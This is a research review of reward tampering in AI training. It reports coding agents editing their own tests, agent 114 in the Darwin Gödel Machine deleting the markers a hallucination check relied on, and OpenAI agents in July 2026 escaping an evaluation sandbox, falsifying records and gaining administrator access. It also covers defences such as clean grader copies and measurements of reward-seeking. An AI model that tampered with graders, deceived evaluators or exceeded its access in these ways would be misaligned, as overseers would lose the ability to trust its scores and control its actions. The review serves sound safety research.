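*Read It Back* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards for training the generator BAGEL, which started with a GenEval score of 84.0. Training on the probability of the prompt raised the score to 89.5, while training on the probability of the answer "yes" lowered it to 83.1. But when Tong and colleagues only selected among finished images, the "Yes" score worked better than the model's confidence in the prompt, reaching 64.3 on GenEval compared with 60.0. The two studies used different models, but the results suggest that a good score for choosing among a few images can still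 be a poor one to train on.

None of these three studies compared a shared judge with a frozen one, so we cannot tell whether rewriting occurred. Their results still show that training on a model's own judgement does not always end in capture. Chen and Pan did not test a reward based on the probability of the prompt, so their result may be specific to the "Yes" score.

Chen and Pan's training settings may also have made capture more likely. The main runs had no KL penalty, and each update used images from a single prompt, whereas Huang and colleagues used 32 prompts per update. With majority-vote rewards, He and colleagues found that training on one problem at a time caused collapse within 20 steps. Chen and Pan ran GenEval only on the final models, so they would have missed any early improvement that stopping sooner could have preserved.

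Both of their generators are small and produce images by gradually removing noise. They ran the full comparison of shared and frozen judges only on Scale-RAE. On Show-o2, they tested the locked judge and the repair, and confirmed that exploiting occurs there too. The direct evidence for rewriting comes from one model with small adapters, and nobody has yet repeated the experiment on a larger generator or on a language model that grades its own text.

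## Agents that edit the program that scores them

A coding agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files, can change its scorer directly, whereas the judge in Chen and Pan's image generator changed as a side effect of training. Developers usually grade a coding agent's work with tests, which are short programs that check whether other programs behave correctly. These tests are files, so the agent may be able to edit them. *Truthgate* (2026) points out that benchmarks such as SWE-bench, in which agents fix bugs in real software projects, run their tests on the project folder that the agent leaves behind. The agent therefore controls much of what determines its score. On another benchmark, ImpossibleBench, leading models often passed tasks that no honest solution could pass, sometimes by modifying the tests.

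In an early experiment on this behaviour, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on a sequence of tasks that began with flattering a user's political views and went on to altering a checklist that determined its grade. They then gave it a task it had not trained on, in which it could edit the code that computed its reward. In rare cases it edited that code, and in some of those it also covered up the change. Retraining the model to behave well on the early tasks made the tampering less common but did not eliminate it.

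### Keeping a clean copy out of reach

A frozen copy of the tests protects against tampering if the agent cannot write to it. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, grades every submission with its own clean copy of the project and the checking code. Reviewers read all 2,912 trials by fourteen models and found 38 in which the agent pursued the score without doing the intended work. One model edited the program that collects its changes in order to hide some that the rules did not allow. No attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score.

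The clean copy did not stop every exploit. Eight of the 38 attempts still earned some reward because the tasks themselves had gaps that the checks missed. The reviewers set those rewards to zero.

During training, *Maco-RL* (2026) isolated the test files and restored the originals, so an agent's edits to them could not affect its score. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a stricter setup that transfers only the agent's submitted changes to a separate environment and scores them there. This also protects against changes to other software that the tests depend on, which restoring the test files would not undo.

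Neither arrangement stops an agent from finding the answer. Early in Maco-RL, models copied finished solutions from a project's stored history or from leftover copies of its code, until the team removed both. The Beam team also removed such material, and had another language model examine every solution that passed. Solutions that model classified as hacks received no reward.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

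An agent can also defeat a protected scoring program by changing what the program reads. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which this happened. The system is a practical version of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine that tests each rewrite of its code on a coding benchmark instead of requiring a proof that the rewrite will help.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents run on a language model with fixed weights, and only the code around the model changes, such as the tools the agents use to edit files. In each round, an agent modifies its own code to produce a new agent. The program tests the new agent and adds it to an archive if it can still edit code. The program then picks the next agent to modify, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%.

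In a separate run, the goal was to stop the model from hallucinating tool calls. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote out a command and its result without running anything. In one case it reported that six tests had passed, though it had run none. To detect this, the team had the agent's code add special markers to the log at every real use of a tool. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call.

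Each agent attempted three tasks. On each task, it could earn one point for not hallucinating and, only if it earned that, a second for using tools in every call to the model. One agent averaged 1.67 through real improvements. Agents in its lineage had learned to log tool use better and to try measures such as deleting invented results from the output. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had removed the code that added the markers the hallucination check looked for, despite an instruction not to change the markers. The agent still hallucinated, but the check could no longer detect it.

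The team kept the function that checked for hallucinations fixed throughout and hid it from the agents while they modified themselves. Freezing it did not help because the markers it relied on came from code that the agents could edit. In the notation of the first section, agent 114 changed the scorer's input s and left its parameters ψ unchanged. Zhang and colleagues saw this kind of hacking more often when the agents could read the function.

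Selection can reinforce the removal of the markers even though no gradient did. A perfect score makes an agent more likely to be chosen for further modification, and its descendants inherit its code. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) warns that tampering can accumulate this way over successive versions, whereas cheating on a single task does not carry over to later ones.

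The agents in this system could not change the program that managed the archive and chose which agent to modify next. Some later systems have fewer fixed parts. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two of them, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, also let the agent edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

### The July 2026 evaluations at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on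 a message board they had improvised.

The evaluator METR and the research group Redwood Research sent three people to investigate the first week. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents soon found a way to work out the flags without breaking into anything. But the agents believed that the scorer would also read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so hundreds of them worked together to deceive the evaluation. Some tried to substitute an easier version of the software they were supposed to attack, while others tried to falsify the records or tamper with the grading. About 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small.

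The agents did this because they were mistaken about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so they could have passed with the flags they already had.

The agents also altered parts of OpenAI's own evaluation infrastructure. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in one run replaced a trusted software component with a version it controlled. The agent could have completed its task if the evaluation had loaded that version, but OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. On July 19, agents in other evaluation runs gained administrator access to a cluster of research computers, which set off the alert that led to the investigation.

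All of this happened during evaluation, when scores do not normally update a model's weights, but the behaviour may have originated in training. OpenAI reviewed an earlier training run that contributed to the main model involved and found a growing number of attempts to search for hidden files or evaluation code and to probe the limits of the available tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour, and the company thinks this may have contributed to the events in July. In one case from its investigation, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward.

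### Would an advanced agent aim at its reward?

The agents in July reasoned at length about how to satisfy a scorer. Researchers already disagreed about whether reinforcement learning tends to produce systems whose goal is reward. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably try to take control of its reward. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes their argument as a limiting-case analysis, meaning it concerns very capable agents.

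In one example, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen so far: the reward is the number on the box, or it is whatever number the camera sees. The agent can test which is correct by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

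Suppose that the agent normally earns a reward of 0.6 per step, has 1,000 steps left, and would lose 0.1 by covering the camera to test the second hypothesis. If that hypothesis is right, covering the camera earns an extra 0.4 per step, or 400 in total. If the agent gives the hypothesis a probability p, the expected gain from the test is about 400p, which exceeds the loss of 0.1 whenever p is above 0.00025. The agent would therefore leave the camera alone only if it were almost certain of the intended hypothesis.

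The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about how its world works.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands what an experiment can teach it.
- It has no strong built-in preference for the hypothesis that its designers intended.
- The experiment costs little.
- The agent has enough possible actions that some way of controlling its reward exists.
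- It can defeat less capable opponents, including people who try to stop it.

Cohen and colleagues conclude from these that such an agent could have catastrophic effects, because it would keep using resources to make its control of the reward more secure. Planning with the current reward function would not help, just as it did not stop the gridworld agent from adding fake diamonds to its view.

All six assumptions describe an agent that already chooses actions by the reward it expects. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner disputes that training produces such agents, because the computations that reward strengthens need not represent reward. A robot that earns reward for tidying rooms might come to value tidy rooms. It could know all about the camera and still have no reason to cover it, since that would not tidy anything.

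The disagreement is therefore about what a network learns in training, and the mathematics of an ideal planner cannot settle it. Cohen and colleagues could be right about every agent that meets their description, even if no current training method produces such an agent.

### Measuring sensitivity to the grader

Ordinary behaviour is poor evidence in this dispute because an agent aiming for a high score and one aiming to do the task well act alike whenever the scorer rewards good work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed about their grader. It defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on those beliefs.

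They changed the beliefs by training models on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy of a model learned that the grader prefers single quotation marks in program code and that OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. A second copy learned the reverse. The documents described only these preferences and never showed a model acting on them. If R is the share of programs in which a copy mostly uses single quotation marks, the measure is

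gap = R(grader prefers single) − R(grader prefers double)

A positive gap means the model favors the grader's preference. Reversing both preferences matters because a model that learned only about the grader might act as if its developers or users had the same preference.

The team applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They used three coding-style choices and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early versions to the late ones. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the gap changed comparatively little. The growth was clearest on two of the four main tests, and the evidence on the other two was mixed.

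Another experiment gave the models more reason to resist the grader. Each model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often the models broke it.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
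| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each column, the leadership had the opposite preference. The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did in the first column, so most of the difference comes from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

These results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Later versions might have absorbed the documents better, but Højmark and colleagues found that neither this nor the other explanations they examined accounted well for the trend. They also tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified the right party, but a model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader on three of four tests.

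The study is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a policy respond to what it thinks the grader wants. Anthropic has found something similar inside Claude Fable 5, where suppressing the model's internal representation of a grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. These findings make it hard to maintain that trained networks contain nothing resembling a concept of reward, but Turner claims only that they will not primarily value it. The study does not test that claim, because its definition covers both a model that wants approval for its own sake and one that uses approval to get something else. It also does not test whether the models would try to take control of the grader, as Cohen and colleagues predict for more capable agents.

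### Why a tampered score reinforces the tampering

If an agent edits its tests during a trajectory and the edited tests then pass, REINFORCE makes the edit more likely, along with everything else the agent did in that trajectory. Its update formula has no term for the reason behind an action, so the update is the same whether the agent wanted reward, wanted the tests to pass or made the edit by accident. Training raises self-assigned grades in the same way, because the optimiser uses only the number it is given.

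How strongly training reinforces editing the tests depends on the other attempts at the task. Suppose GRPO compares four attempts, one of which edits the tests without solving the task. The table gives that attempt's advantage, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing.

| Honest attempts that solve the task | Edited tests set the reward | A clean copy sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| None of three | +1.73 | 0 |
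| One of three | +1.00 | −0.58 |

The push toward editing the scorer is strongest on tasks that no honest attempt solves, because only the edit earns a reward. Impossible tasks, like some of those in ExploitGym, are therefore especially risky to include in training if the agent can reach its scorer. Scoring with a clean copy of the program removes the push, but it discourages editing only when another attempt succeeds. If all four attempts fail, all four advantages are zero and the habit of editing doesn't change. Giving zero reward to detected hacks, as the Beam team does, has the same limitation, so a designer who wants to train the habit away on impossible tasks has to score an edit below an honest failure.

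The two views differ on how the agent first comes to try the edit. An agent that already aims at reward may look for a way to make the edit, while one without that aim may find it only by chance.

The two views also differ on what the agent learns from the reward. It might learn a narrow habit, such as changing a certain kind of test file when a task is hard, or a general tendency to do whatever the grader rewards. Redwood Research had trained two models on programming tasks that rewarded only passing the tests, and both had learned to modify the test files. Højmark and colleagues measured how far these models sided with the grader on a question of coding style unrelated to tests.

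| Model | Gap before learning to edit tests | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The first model seems to have learned the general tendency, since the invented documents never mentioned editing tests. Redwood's researchers had also noticed that it reasoned more openly about reward than the second model did. The smaller change in Kimi K2.5 is consistent with a narrower habit, but it may also be because the documents described OpenAI's graders and leadership, while Kimi K2.5 was built by another company.
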